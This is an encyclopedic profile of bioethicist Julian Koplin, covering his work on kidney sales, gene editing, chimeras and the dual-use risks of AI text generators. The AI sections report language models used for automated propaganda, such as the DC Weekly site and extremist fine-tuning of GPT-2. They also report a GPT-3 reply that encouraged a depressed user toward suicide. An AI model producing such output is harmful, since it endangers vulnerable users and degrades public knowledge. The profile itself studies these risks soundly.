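# Julian Koplin: a bioethicist's path from kidney markets to AI-written text

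## Training, posts and early work on kidney markets and biotechnology, to 2022

Julian Koplin is a lecturer in bioethics at Monash University in Melbourne, Australia. Bioethics is the study of moral questions in medicine and the life sciences, and Koplin has worked on human organs and tissue, stem cells, embryos and new technologies. Since 2019 these technologies have included language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets them write. This work is related to other work in bioethics, since much of the field concerns techniques that come into use before anyone knows how safe they are. AI is also used in medicine, for instance in choosing embryos for fertility treatment.

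Koplin's background is in philosophy. Monash University awarded Koplin a PhD in bioethics in 2017, according to Melbourne Law School's staff profile, *Dr Julian Koplin*. The profile does not give the thesis title, but the papers Koplin published as a doctoral student concern the sale of kidneys. From 2018 to 2022 Koplin was a research fellow at the University of Melbourne, in a joint post at the law school and the Biomedical Ethics Research Group at the Murdoch Children's Research Institute. An author page in the university's online magazine, Pursuit's *Dr Julian Koplin*, lists articles on human-monkey embryos and on how human AI-written language can sound. Koplin returned to Monash at about the end of that fellowship. Monash gives no starting date for the lectureship, but lists Koplin as a chief investigator on a project that began on 5 December 2022. By July 2023 Koplin was giving evidence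 as a Monash lecturer to the Parliament of Victoria's *Inquiry into increasing the number of registered organ and tissue donors* (2023).

### The case against paying for kidneys

A healthy person can live with one kidney, and far too few kidneys are available for the patients who need them. In the United States, 103,223 people are on the transplant waiting list and seventeen die each day waiting for an organ, according to *Organ Markets, Options, and an Over-Inclusiveness Objection*. Almost every country relies on unpaid donation. Some philosophers and doctors support adding a regulated kidney market, a legal system that pays living people for a kidney under medical and state supervision.

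Nobody in this debate thinks that present-day kidney sellers do well. The philosopher Semrau (2017), in *Reassessing the Likely Harms to Kidney Vendors in Regulated Organ Markets*, favours trials of payment but accepts the evidence of harm, including a well-known study from Chennai, India, in which most sellers regretted the sale, suffered in health and work, and were no better off financially. Defenders of a market blame the black market for these harms. They argue that brokers cheat sellers and clinics neglect them, and that regulation would solve these problems.

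Koplin, in *Assessing the Likely Harms to Kidney Vendors in Regulated Organ Markets*, an article of 2014, tested that answer against the medical and anthropological literature on black markets and on Iran, where paying donors is legal. Koplin later described the reading as "a very unpleasant slog". Four kinds of harm looked likely to survive regulation:

- Losing a kidney may be more dangerous for the very poor than for the comfortable. Research from Egypt found the operation harder on people without clean water or enough food who live by heavy labour.
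- Offering follow-up care does not mean that sellers get it. In India before the ban, and in Iran, sellers stayed away from doctors even though the sale was legal, partly out of shame and partly out of distrust.
- Many sellers report depression, anxiety and isolation. Some in Pakistan felt like "half a man"; some in Bangladesh feared God's judgment for having sold a gift.
- Full payment did not buy a way out of poverty. Most had sold to escape debt, few managed it, and many then struggled to find or keep work.

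Koplin concluded that kidney sellers usually end up worse off than before the sale. If so, defenders of markets can no longer claim that the trade benefits both buyer and seller, and have to weigh the patient's gain against the seller's loss.

Semrau calls this reasoning an argument by subtraction because it takes all the recorded harms, removes those that black-market abuse explains, and attributes the rest to selling itself. Semrau objects that regulated markets differ from one another. What happens to a day labourer who has open surgery in Iran is little guide to what would happen to a carefully screened American who has keyhole surgery, and it must matter whether "full payment" means $1,410 or $100,000. Most of the four harms also have remedies that others had already proposed. Clinics can screen by income if poverty makes the operation riskier, and buyers can pay in instalments due at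 each check-up if sellers skip them. Stigma varies between cultures and can fade, and the law can require higher payments if the money is too little.

Koplin had considered screening sellers by income but thought it would leave too few of them. He cited a survey of Swiss medical students in which two-thirds of those willing to sell a kidney would do so only in serious financial difficulty. Semrau uses the same survey to argue that there would be enough sellers. Some 27 percent of the students were willing to sell in some circumstances, nearly 7 percent would sell to secure their future without being in hardship, and another 2 percent would sell to buy luxuries. The United States needs only about one seller a year for every 9,000 people. Those figures are hard to dispute, though a survey answer is weak evidence that someone would go through with the operation.

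Semrau also objects that Koplin asks whether sellers are worse off after the sale than before it, when what matters for policy is whether they are worse off than if they had not been allowed to sell. Someone who sells a kidney to pay for a wife's cancer treatment may end up worse off than before and still have chosen well, because the alternative was her death. Regret is also weak evidence, since a person who regrets one option has not lived through the other. Koplin had anticipated the objection that a ban harms people who want to sell, and argued that their distress comes from poverty rather than the ban. Semrau's argument is stronger here, because a law against badly paid fruit picking would hurt the pickers who lost their jobs, whatever had made them poor.

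The objection succeeds against the stronger of Koplin's two claims. Koplin wrote in one place that some harms "may persist" in a well-regulated system, and in another that sellers "will usually" be left worse off. The evidence supports the first claim but not the second for a market of the kind Semrau describes, because the studies come from very different markets. Semrau's two arguments also conflict with each other. Semrau answers the health risks by screening out the poor, yet opposes prohibition because it takes from desperate people the best of their bad options. Screening out the poor would also take that option from them. Koplin's reply in the same issue of the journal, *Kidney sales and market regulation* (2017), disputes that sellers gain even from today's black market and questions whether the proposed rules are feasible or would work. Neither side can settle the comparison that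 Semrau rightly asks for without figures on what becomes of people who wanted to sell a kidney and could not.

Other critics of the 2014 article took a middle course. Jecker, in *Selling Ourselves*, would tolerate sales within limits.

### Pressure, gifts and the burden of proof

Koplin also argues that a regulated market could harm people even if it paid sellers well, looked after them and their operations went smoothly. Building on work by the philosopher Simon Rippon, he objects that a new option changes the situation of everyone who has it, including those who turn it down. A debtor who cannot legally sell a kidney can tell a moneylender that there is nothing left to sell, but once the sale is legal, the debtor has to justify keeping the kidney.

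In *Choice, pressure and markets in kidneys*, Koplin (2017) defends the argument against critics who reply that the option to sell a kidney harms only people whom others pressure into that particular sale, and that this would be rare in a legal market. Some direct evidence against these critics comes from sellers in Iran's legal market and in black markets, who report that moneylenders, husbands or other relatives pressed them to sell, as Koplin wrote in a blog post quoted in Symons's *Choice and non-choice in an organ market*. Lenders may also offer worse terms once they expect borrowers to "mortgage" a kidney, and there is some evidence that this has happened. This second effect matters more for the argument because it reaches people whom nobody has asked to sell. Koplin also thinks that a regulated market that excluded financially vulnerable people would struggle to find enough sellers,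 but the Swiss arithmetic again counts against this view.

Semrau replied in *Understanding choice, pressure and markets in kidneys*, objecting that Koplin had misread a distinction between pressure to vend and pressure with the option to vend. A person under pressure to vend faces a demand for the kidney itself, while a person under pressure with the option to vend faces a demand for money and could meet it by selling a kidney. Banning sales helps the first person but leaves the second with the same debt and one fewer way to pay it. The distinction is a good one, but it doesn't easily cover cases where legal sales lead lenders to offer poor people worse terms, because the option to sell then makes them worse off. There is little evidence so far on how large this effect would be in a well-run market.

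Another worry about kidney markets is their effect on everyone else. Richard Titmuss, a British scholar of social policy, had argued that giving blood without payment fosters solidarity among strangers and that a market in blood weakens it. Many writers on kidney sales thought this irrelevant to living organ donors. Koplin disagreed in a 2015 paper, which Oakley (2015), in *Editorial*, introduced as an extension of Titmuss's case to kidneys. It appeared alongside a commentary in which Jeremy Shearmur questioned the appeal to solidarity. Koplin also made a testable claim, that paid selling would undermine unpaid giving, and pointed to Iranian patients who preferred to buy from a stranger even though a relative was willing to donate. Semrau replied that this shows sales replacing gifts, with no fall in the total. That is a fair point about supply, but it does not address Titmuss's main concern,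 which was what people owe one another and only secondarily how much blood they give.

These disputes raise the question of who has to prove what. Janet Radcliffe Richards, a philosopher at Oxford, had proposed a method for settling it in *The Ethics of Transplants*. She argued that because more kidneys would save lives, there is a presumption in favour of allowing payment, which opponents must defeat. She then considered each objection in turn. On her account, opponents who object that payment has bad effects need positive evidence from properly regulated markets and must show that the harm outweighs the benefit. Even then, prohibition is justified only as a last resort.

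In *Kidney Sales and the Burden of Proof* (2019), Koplin and Michael Selgelid, a bioethicist at Monash, reject the method. They point out that a first-glance case is easy to make. One can start from the danger of putting pressure on the poor and get a presumption against markets, or start from the same shortage of kidneys and get a presumption in favour of an "organ draft" that picks donors by lot. They add that an opponent's failure to prove a case does not show that no case exists. They also argue that the demand for evidence is lopsided, since Radcliffe Richards asks opponents for evidence that only a legal market could supply, while the claim that a market would increase the supply of kidneys is not held to the same test.

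Their best point is that objections to kidney sales could be decisive together even if none is decisive alone. Suppose a car buyer starts with a presumption in favour of the safest car. A rival is cheaper and more reliable, but neither advantage alone outweighs its lower safety. The buyer might still sensibly prefer the rival because it has both advantages. A method that rejects each objection before considering the next would miss this combined effect.

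Radcliffe Richards, in *Not a Defence of Organ Markets*, replied that the two had mistaken both her conclusions and her arguments for them. If she is right, they refuted a position she does not hold, though the car example is still a good objection to the people who do reason that way. If neither side carries the burden of proof, Koplin's own 2014 article is also weaker than it seemed. It faulted defenders of markets for lacking evidence that regulated sales would benefit sellers, but that gap only weakens the case for a market and does not rule out the cautious trial Semrau requested.

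Koplin's later position is milder than flat opposition to giving donors money. Before the Parliament of Victoria in 2023, Koplin granted that there is a powerful reason to favour anything likely to increase the supply of organs. Koplin named pressure as the most strongly held objection to inducements; for example, a brother to whom you owe money might tell you to sell a kidney. Koplin wanted reimbursement to go further, so that giving a kidney would leave the donor no poorer, and noted that Australia covered some lost wages, at the minimum wage, and nothing for childcare. Koplin was very cautious about payment above that point, because it becomes hard to tell compensation from a reason to donate.

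### Heritable gene editing and the precautionary principle

At Melbourne, Koplin turned to risks that nobody could yet measure, such as those of germline gene editing. This technique changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that the resulting child can pass on. It could spare families a serious inherited disease, but it could also introduce errors that appear only in old age, after the next generation has inherited them. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from edited embryos and was widely condemned.

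In *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle*, Koplin, Gyngell and Savulescu (2019) questioned the common assumption that the principle would rule the technique out. The principle gives uncertain but grave threats more weight than a plain sum of expected costs and benefits would. A weak version holds only that lack of certainty is no excuse for inaction, which is true but hardly disputed in the debate. A very strong version forbids whatever might cause serious harm. As the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected, this can forbid every course at once, since doing nothing may cause serious harm too. Requiring precautions to pass a cost-benefit test removes the contradiction, but then the test decides which precautions to take and the precautionary principle adds nothing.

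They wanted a principle that departs from expected utility (each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, then summed) and still gives an answer. One candidate is maximin, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Another is their own "sufficientarian" principle, which gives special weight to keeping people above a decent level of well-being or bringing them up to it. Their examples use a scale from 0 (death) to 100, with 80 as the threshold for a decent life. The table compares the three rules.

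| Level without editing | Result of editing | Expected level with editing | Expected utility | Maximin | Sufficientarian principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% chance of 100, 1% chance of 9 | 99.09 | Edit | Do not edit | Edit |
| 95 | 99% chance of 100, 1% chance of 0 | 99 | Edit | Do not edit | Do not edit |
| 50 | 99% chance of 100, 1% chance of 0 | 99 | Edit | Do not edit | Edit |

The case of the person at 10 shows why maximin is too cautious when the odds are known. Following it means giving up a near-certain gain of 90 points to avoid a tiny chance of losing one. The new principle and expected utility give different answers for the person at 95. Editing gains four points on average, but someone who already lives well would be risking death for a small improvement. For the person at 50, the same one percent risk of death is worth taking. Koplin and colleagues apply this to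 He's experiment, which aimed to make healthy embryos resistant to HIV. The children could expect decent lives without it, so there was especially strong reason not to expose them to the risk.

The threshold leads to opposite conclusions about people whose lives are almost equally good. If one person at 79 and another at 81 are both offered the gamble with a one percent risk of death, then under the principle the first should accept and the second should refuse. It is also unclear how small a risk must be before someone at 95 may take it, because the paper doesn't quantify "special weight".

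The principle also doesn't decide for or against germline editing as a whole. The philosopher Russell Powell had argued that modern medicine lets harmful mutations build up, so that later generations would depend ever more on treatments that a social collapse could take away. If Powell is right, leaving the germline alone also threatens people's chances of a decent life. The three authors call the risks of editing and of not editing largely symmetrical and wait for better data. They are firmer in advising that editing should correct catastrophic mutations and protect long-term health before it changes cosmetic traits. This result is modest but unexpected, because people usually invoke the principle to stop research.

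### Moral status and part-human animals

Koplin returned to the organ shortage through research on chimeras, here meaning animals with both human and animal cells. Scientists can edit an animal embryo so that it cannot grow a certain organ, then add stem cells from another species to form that organ instead. In 2010 a team grew rat pancreases in mice this way. In 2017 researchers at the Salk Institute in California reported pig fetuses with a low proportion of human cells, grown for 28 days in a sow. An organ grown from a patient's own cells might not require lifelong anti-rejection drugs, and nobody would have to sell a kidney.

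In *Time to rethink the law on part-human chimeras*, Koplin and Savulescu (2019) point out that Australia's 2002 statute bans putting animal cells into a human embryo but does not mention putting human cells into an animal embryo. In theory, a scientist could bring such an animal to birth without breaking that law. They give little weight to the objection that this is unnatural, since vaccines are unnatural too. They are concerned about moral status, the degree to which a being's interests count morally for its own sake. Human cells might reach the animal's brain, and mice implanted with human glial cells, a kind of supporting brain cell, had already done better at learning and memory. An animal changed enough might have claims that laboratories are not set up to respect, and the existing rules on animal research generally ignore degrees of moral status.

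Guarding against that requires knowing what to look for, and the usual answer is capacities that only humans have. Koplin argued against this answer in *Human-Animal Chimeras* (2019), published in the *Hastings Center Report*, a leading bioethics journal. Some uniquely human mental capacities do not matter morally, and some that do matter, such as the capacity to suffer, are not uniquely human. A capacity also does not stop mattering when it is found in another species. If pigs proved to be self-aware, it would be sensible to give pigs more moral weight rather than to give self-awareness less.

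Koplin took up the philosopher Joshua Shepherd's suggestion that a being's moral status depends on the value of the conscious experiences it can have, rather than on how it compares with humans. Degrazia (2019), in *Human‐Animal Chimeras, “Human” Cognitive Capacities, and Moral Status*, preferred this approach but noted that Koplin had not worked out a model in any detail. On such a view, a being capable of loving affection might take priority over one with only the most basic feelings. Julie Tannenbaum, in *The Moral Status of Human-Animal Chimeras with Human Brain Cells* (2019), interpreted the worry about chimeras differently, starting from the judgment, shared by nearly everyone, that an adult and a toddler both have a higher status than a rat. Toddlers are a problem for Koplin's proposal because, if richer experience means higher status, a toddler might rank below an adult, which few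 people would accept. In *Animals with Human Cells in Their Brains* (2019), Karen Maschke considered what the proposal would mean for laboratories.

The exchange ran into 2020, when the journal printed a letter by Benjamin Capps, "Chimeras and the Problem of Other Minds", and, on the same page, *Julian J. Koplin Replies*. The problem of other minds is serious for any theory of this type, because nobody can observe an animal's experience directly, and an ethics committee would have to infer its value from behaviour and anatomy.

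In *Moral uncertainty and the farming of human-pig chimeras*, Koplin and Wilkinson (2019) examined the argument that farming human-pig chimeras for organs risks a grave wrong because their moral status is uncertain and might be high. They found that much the same argument applies to ordinary farmed pigs. This could be a reason to worry more about pig farming or to worry less about chimeras, and the argument from uncertainty alone is not enough to decide between them.

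Another response is to make sure the animals never develop these capacities. The International Society for Stem Cell Research had observed that self-consciousness takes years of human upbringing, which a laboratory animal would not get. Koplin objected in 2022, in *Response to the ISSCR guidelines on human–animal chimera research*, that this ties moral status to the capacities a being has and ignores those it could develop. The same rule, applied to a human infant, could excuse infanticide, or neglect severe enough to keep the child's mind from developing.

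## From experiments with GPT-2 to the paper on dual use, 2019 to 2023

Koplin began experimenting with language models while the papers on part-human animals were still appearing. In February 2019 the American company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage in the style of its opening. The company held back the full model for fear of misuse and released weaker versions first. In *The very human language of AI*, published in the university magazine Pursuit, Koplin (2019) described spending hours playing with such models.

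In one of the first experiments, Koplin typed in four lines from T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* about Madame Sosostris, a fortune-teller with a bad cold. OpenAI's model continued in verse that still mentioned her cards and called her "the most dangerous woman in a nation". Other prompts produced academic papers with a mix of real and made-up references, and one paper cited a monograph by Koplin's colleague Julian Savulescu on why a book should have four chapters.

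Koplin also generated an article headed "Why Julian Koplin should resign as a philosopher". Its invented details included a post in a national association of philosophers and an office with posters of Mao and Churchill. It also attributed to Koplin the opinion that nobody should tell scholars whether they may speak, which Koplin was happy to accept. The slander was mild, but the worry was that enough stories of this kind might eventually destroy a researcher's reputation or lose a politician an election, "or so the theory goes", as Koplin put it.

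Most of the article is about the impression that somebody is behind the text. Koplin built a website, Humans of an Unreal City, that pairs monologues written by one AI with photographs, generated by another, of people who do not exist. The texts describe childhood trauma, loveless marriages and the heat of the sun. Koplin compared these invented people with octopuses, whose intelligence is hard to recognise because their bodies and behaviour are so unlike ours, and with animals that have human brain cells, which might have richer mental lives than their appearance suggests. Koplin concluded that we are "poorly equipped to intuit what kinds of things have a mental life".

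The website is good evidence that people see minds where there are none. It can't show that people also miss minds that are there, so Koplin relies on the example of the octopus for that. Koplin also says the website's characters are "obviously" the work of programs without feeling. That was reasonable to believe about GPT-2, but if intuition is as unreliable as Koplin argues, the belief needs support from facts about how the programs work, and Koplin doesn't give any.

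### Fission, mousepox and fake news

The political worry became the subject of "Dual-use implications of AI text generation", a paper published in *Ethics and Information Technology* in May 2023. Koplin wrote the first draft before November 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the largest GPT-2 model, and later added material on its successor, GPT-3. When the paper came out, ChatGPT had been public for about half a year, and Koplin writes in a note in the introduction that its release makes the arguments more urgent. Some of the earlier playfulness remains in the footnotes. Koplin had given a draft to Grover, a news-writing model from the Allen Institute, and asked for a title, and one of its suggestions was "AI language models are not just about cat GIFs."

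Much of the framework comes from Michael Selgelid, Koplin's co-author in the kidney debate, who had spent years studying biological research that could help terrorists. Following Selgelid, Koplin calls a technology dual use if people could use it for good or bad ends, especially where the bad ends could be disastrous. The philosopher Seumas Miller's narrower definition covers large-scale harm from malice or culpable negligence, but not accidents that nobody could have foreseen. A dual-use problem arises when it is unclear how to prevent the harm without losing the benefit.

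Koplin's first example is nuclear fission. The physicists who discovered the chain reaction had to decide whether to publish, and those in France who published contributed to the development of the atomic bomb. The second example is an Australian experiment from 2001. Researchers altered the mousepox virus, hoping to control pests by making mice infertile, but the new virus killed the mice, even those that were naturally resistant or vaccinated. Someone could use the same technique to make smallpox that defeats the human vaccine. In 2004, concern about such experiments led the United States to set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises on the oversight and publication of dangerous research.

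Koplin thought language models posed three threats. The first is automated fake news. People already write fake news, but paying them is expensive. Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 producing almost 1,000 items a week at its height around the 2016 American election, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. The second is astroturfing, which means faking grassroots opinion, for instance with thousands of varied posts or product reviews that seem to come from ordinary people. The third is that publishers could, through carelessness rather than malice, flood the internet with text from a model that has no understanding of the facts. GPT-3 had produced a warning that cranberry juice mixed with grape juice is poisonous, and in a test of its medical advice, its reply to a user who asked for help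 with depression encouraged suicide. Koplin argues that all three threats make it harder for people to know what is true, and so to run their own lives or vote sensibly.

Koplin drew on a 2019 study by Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell University, and Miles McCain for evidence that readers would believe such text. Their report first appeared in *Foreign Affairs*, and Majalla reprinted it as *Not Your Father's Bots*. They gave a weaker public version of GPT-2 the first two paragraphs of a *New York Times* story about the seizure of a North Korean ship, had it write twenty continuations, and picked the three most convincing. Each of 500 respondents read the two genuine paragraphs, followed by either one of those three continuations or the rest of the real story. Between 58 and 72 percent found the GPT-2 versions credible, compared with 83 percent for the original.

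Koplin gives these figures without mentioning the selection or the genuine opening, both of which make the result less surprising. The study measured how well a person and a program could deceive readers together. Kreps and McCain expected propagandists to work this way, with a human writing the false opening and the machine filling in the rest, but the study provides little evidence about fake news that nobody edits.

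Koplin was right, though, to expect that better models would narrow the gap. In *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, Stefkovics and Gere (2026) showed headlines about the war in Ukraine to 27,000 people in 27 European countries. Respondents rated 47 percent of the AI-written headlines as mostly or completely real, compared with 44 percent of the human-written ones.

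The paper ended by saying that there was still a window in which people knew the risks and nobody had yet put the technology to malicious use. A real case came four months after publication, when DC Weekly, a Russian-linked site posing as an American news outlet, switched to GPT-3. Until then it had copied articles from other outlets almost word for word. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, found that after the switch its daily output rose to 2.4 times that of its busier earlier period. They also had 880 American adults read articles from before and after the switch. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods, and the small drop in persuasiveness was not statistically significant.

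Wack and colleagues acknowledge that something else at the site may have changed at the same time. The machine-written articles also served a more modest purpose than Koplin had imagined. They probably served mainly to make the site look like a working newspaper, so that its operators could plant a dozen or so invented stories among them. One of these, about yachts supposedly bought by Ukraine's president, spread to tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress.

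### How much harm is enough?

Koplin anticipated the objection that this stretches the term "dual use", since fake news seems much less dangerous than nuclear war or an engineered plague. Koplin replied that the risk to human life and happiness matters morally, whatever the mechanism, and that a definition tied to a list of microbes or chemicals would miss equally dangerous work in other fields. Koplin also granted that a term covering every technology with a remote chance of misuse would be useless and would burden harmless research.

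Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (published in the *Journal of Responsible Innovation* in 2024), use Koplin's definition of dual use technologies, those "that could be used for either good or bad purposes", as their example of one that is too broad. They point out that it covers kitchen knives, which cooks need and which also figure in at least half of knife crimes, yet nobody holds the manufacturer responsible. Grinbaum and Adomaitis would count a technology as dual use only if it had a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malevolent or negligent use.

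This reading of Koplin is unfair. The quotation stops just before the words about disastrous consequences, and the test that Grinbaum and Adomaitis propose is close to the narrower definition that Koplin takes from Miller. They even reach the same verdict as Koplin. They find an AI counterpart for each of the seven kinds of experiment that the American biosecurity board singled out. For example, the counterpart of research that disrupts immunity is research that outpaces fact-checking and other means of verification.

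Knives are still a harder case than either side acknowledges. Knife crime does great harm in total, and the harm from fake news is also the sum of many small harms, so the degree of harm can't be the only test. A better test would also include how much harm a single user can do, and it would cover language models but not knives. A person with a knife can attack a few people, while a few people with a language model can fill a newspaper every day.

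Koplin's case that fake news does great harm is weaker. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain noted that most readers do not necessarily change their minds after exposure to misinformation. They thought it could still do damage by entrenching existing divisions, or by creating so much noise that people stop listening. Such damage is plausible but much harder to measure than deaths from smallpox.

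### Safeguards along the pipeline

Before a dual-use technology hurts anyone, somebody has to choose the research and succeed at it, the result has to reach people with bad intentions, and they have to use it effectively. Koplin calls this sequence the dual-use pipeline. Each stage is a chance to intervene, and because different people control different stages, the responsibility is collective. Miller and Selgelid had used the term "web of prevention" for a set of safeguards that different actors run across all the stages. The table applies Koplin's main suggestions to automated fake news.

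| Stage | Safeguard | Who could run it | What it could do about automated fake news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing research | Training and codes of conduct | Universities, professional bodies | Get researchers to think about propaganda before they build a more fluent model |
| Choosing research | Ethics review | Universities, companies, governments | Question, change or stop a risky project |
| Choosing research | Funding rules | Public funders, investors | Withhold money unless the benefits outweigh the risk of misuse |
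| Publishing | Advisory board | Government with outside experts | Advise on whether to publish a model or method |
| Publishing | Staged release | The developer | Watch for misuse of a weaker model before releasing a stronger one |
| Use | Detection | Online platforms, readers | Filter out or flag machine-written articles |
| Use | Public literacy | Schools, media, governments | Leave fewer readers who believe a false story |

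Koplin thought AI researchers had neglected the early safeguards, but these are hard to apply to a general-purpose tool. A committee reviewing the mousepox experiment could have looked at one virus and one technique, while one reviewing GPT-3 would have had to weigh DC Weekly against translation, speech recognition and everything else the model might be good for. Funding rules work in American biology because the National Institutes of Health pays for much of the research and can insist that the scientific benefits outweigh the risk of misuse. No public funder can impose such conditions on the companies that build the leading language models, so the pressure would have to come from investors.

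Koplin acknowledges that the evidence for codes of conduct is weak. In a controlled study, technology professionals who had just read their field's ethics code responded to ethical problems no differently from those who had not. Koplin still presumes that training could work as well in AI as in medicine. That seems optimistic, since doctors can lose the right to practise if they ignore their code, while programmers usually can't.

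For the publishing stage, Koplin adopts Selgelid's idea of a mixed panel of officials, scientists, security experts and ethicists. Scientists judging alone may lack security expertise and have careers to advance, and officials on their own may undervalue the research.

Detection looked more promising in 2019 than it does now. OpenAI built a program that caught about 95 percent of the largest GPT-2 model's output, but even then judged this too low to rely on by itself. Human readers do worse. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people and found that the participants could not reliably tell machine-written news from human-written news. Only about 2 percent of the texts were by humans, so the comparison is weak, but the result agrees with the European survey.

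Telling readers that AI wrote a text may not help much either. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, describes an experiment on more than 1,500 Americans in which such a label had no effect on how persuasive policy messages were, although most participants believed it. Detection is therefore probably more useful to platforms trying to remove fake accounts than to readers deciding what to believe.

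Koplin argued for public literacy with a comparison borrowed from Selgelid. The damage fake news can do depends on how well readers judge sources, just as the damage terrorists could do with polio depends on how many people are vaccinated. Koplin wanted measures against all fake news, whether people or machines wrote it, and the European figures support this. Stefkovics and Gere found that respondents rated 57 percent of true headlines as mostly or completely real, but only 34 percent of false ones. More educated and more reflective people were better at telling true headlines from false ones, but no group could tell machine-written headlines from human-written ones. Teaching people to check claims is therefore more likely to work than teaching them to spot AI prose.

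An anonymous reviewer of Koplin's paper had warned that alerting people to AI-written news might make them distrust all news. The risk is real, since the same respondents already did not rate 43 percent of the true headlines favourably.

### Why staged release was not enough

When Koplin was writing, nearly all the discussion was about staged release. OpenAI released four versions of GPT-2 over nine months, each larger than the last, and watched for misuse between releases. In August 2019 it planned to release the largest in "a few months", unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the current version changed its mind. That month two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, built their own copy of the largest model and posted it online. OpenAI at first gave only selected users access to GPT-3, and outside developers again released an open model, GPT-J,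 which Koplin describes as rivalling GPT-3.

Koplin compares this to the case of the physicist Leo Szilard, who was still debating whether to publish the chain reaction when the French team published it. The comparison also counts against some of Koplin's other suggestions. If one careful scientist could not keep fission secret, an advisory board in one country can't do much about a model that students elsewhere can copy. Koplin accepts that a moratorium on larger models would be hard to enforce beyond the big laboratories. The same difficulty applies to Koplin's suggestion that developers might choose not to build more convincing models.

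When OpenAI released the largest model in November 2019, it conceded the point about copying and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. That was true but not very reassuring, because a few months of monitoring can catch only people who are quick to misuse a model. DC Weekly switched to AI almost four years later. Delaying the release did allow time for research, however. During the delay, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies.

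Koplin does not say which safeguards to adopt, and states outright that the aim was not to recommend a specific course of action. The choice depends on how much scientific openness is worth and how cautious to be when nobody can estimate the risk, and Koplin mentions the precautionary principle as one option. Koplin argues against absolute openness with the example of a recipe for a germ as deadly and contagious as smallpox, which nobody would want published, but admits that this settles only the extreme case. For ordinary language models, the paper lists considerations, and it would have been more useful if Koplin had ranked them.

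### Release practice in late 2026

Developers have since moved in the direction Koplin wanted, though mostly for other reasons. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company contains models in closed environments during research, tests and monitors them while its own staff use them, and guards against misuse once the public has access. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI proposed intervening earlier. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. This is close to the early review Koplin had proposed, but Koplin was concerned with people misusing a model, while OpenAI is also worried about what the model itself might do.

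The danger has also changed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, also from September 2026, reports that with the right tools and access, its model Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That capability would count as dual use even under a narrow definition.

Koplin's web of prevention requires different actors who can check one another, so one company running safeguards at every stage does not qualify. The law now provides some of these checks. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But OpenAI's monitoring and release decisions cannot control a model that someone else has published for anyone to download, and such a model is good enough for fake news.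 In the study by Loth and colleagues, readers rated text from small open models no differently from text by GPT-4o.

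## AI-written essays and papers: credit, blame and plagiarism, 2022 to 2026

In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's public release, Koplin and Joshua Hatherley, both then at Monash, wrote about it for the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog. Their post, *It has become possible to use cutting-edge AI language models*, opens with an essay on why students should not hand in machine-written work. Readers then learn that ChatGPT wrote the essay and, a few paragraphs later, that it also wrote that announcement. Koplin and Hatherley promised that the rest was their own.

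They thought neither text was brilliant, but said they could not have distinguished either from a competent undergraduate's work. They already knew where the texts came from, and nobody marked the essays blind, but both were experienced teachers and would probably have given a high grade to ChatGPT's answer to a question about justice and research into slowing ageing.

The post also looks at subtler faults. Koplin and Hatherley asked ten times for a short story beginning "The woman was a". In two stories she was "a force of nature", and in the other eight she was "a force to be reckoned with". The stories about men varied somewhat more. A filter for offensive text would miss this pattern because none of it is insulting, but Koplin and Hatherley thought it restrictive for a group to appear in only one role.

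Their main complaint was that language models are bullshitters. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt used that word for people who, unlike liars, who must keep track of the truth to hide it, speak without regard to whether what they say is true. Koplin and Hatherley thought this described a program that has learned how words go together but has no knowledge of the world. One of their examples was Galactica, a science model from Meta, which produced the claim that 28 giraffes had flown on lunar missions. Other writers later made the same case in the paper "ChatGPT is bullshit", whose abstract appears on Data Ethics Club's *ChatGPT is Bullsh\*t*.

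The label explains why a model's errors sound as confident as its correct answers, but it does not show how often the errors occur, since a process indifferent to truth can still be reliable. Koplin's examples date from 2022 and 2023. Koplin warned at the time that the limitations might soon disappear, recalling that Wilbur Wright in 1901 had thought flight at least fifty years away. Models can now write publishable philosophy. In August 2026 the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published an article written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude. An expert still had to check it. The philosopher Simon Goldstein supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected some errors, according to Goldstein's *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*.

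Several of the post's remedies have also dated. Koplin and Hatherley suggested setting questions on little-known papers or recent events, which ChatGPT knew little about, though they saw that students could get round this. Models that search the web have since weakened this remedy further. They doubted that detection software could catch lightly edited essays, and feared that students who happen to write like a machine would be punished. They also considered letting students use AI as a writing assistant and marking them on argument more than on prose. The handwritten exam in class, which they called a "desperate measure", is the one remedy that better models do not undermine. In February 2023 Koplin published another article on the technology, "Generative AI is Dangerous: But not for the reasons you might think", with Robert Sparrow and Gene Flenady.

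### Who deserves credit for a careless prompt

Koplin also joined Porsdam Mann, Earp and eleven others in writing *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry*, a comment published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in May 2023. Much had already been written about who is to blame when AI does harm, and the comment addresses who, if anyone, can take credit when AI does good.

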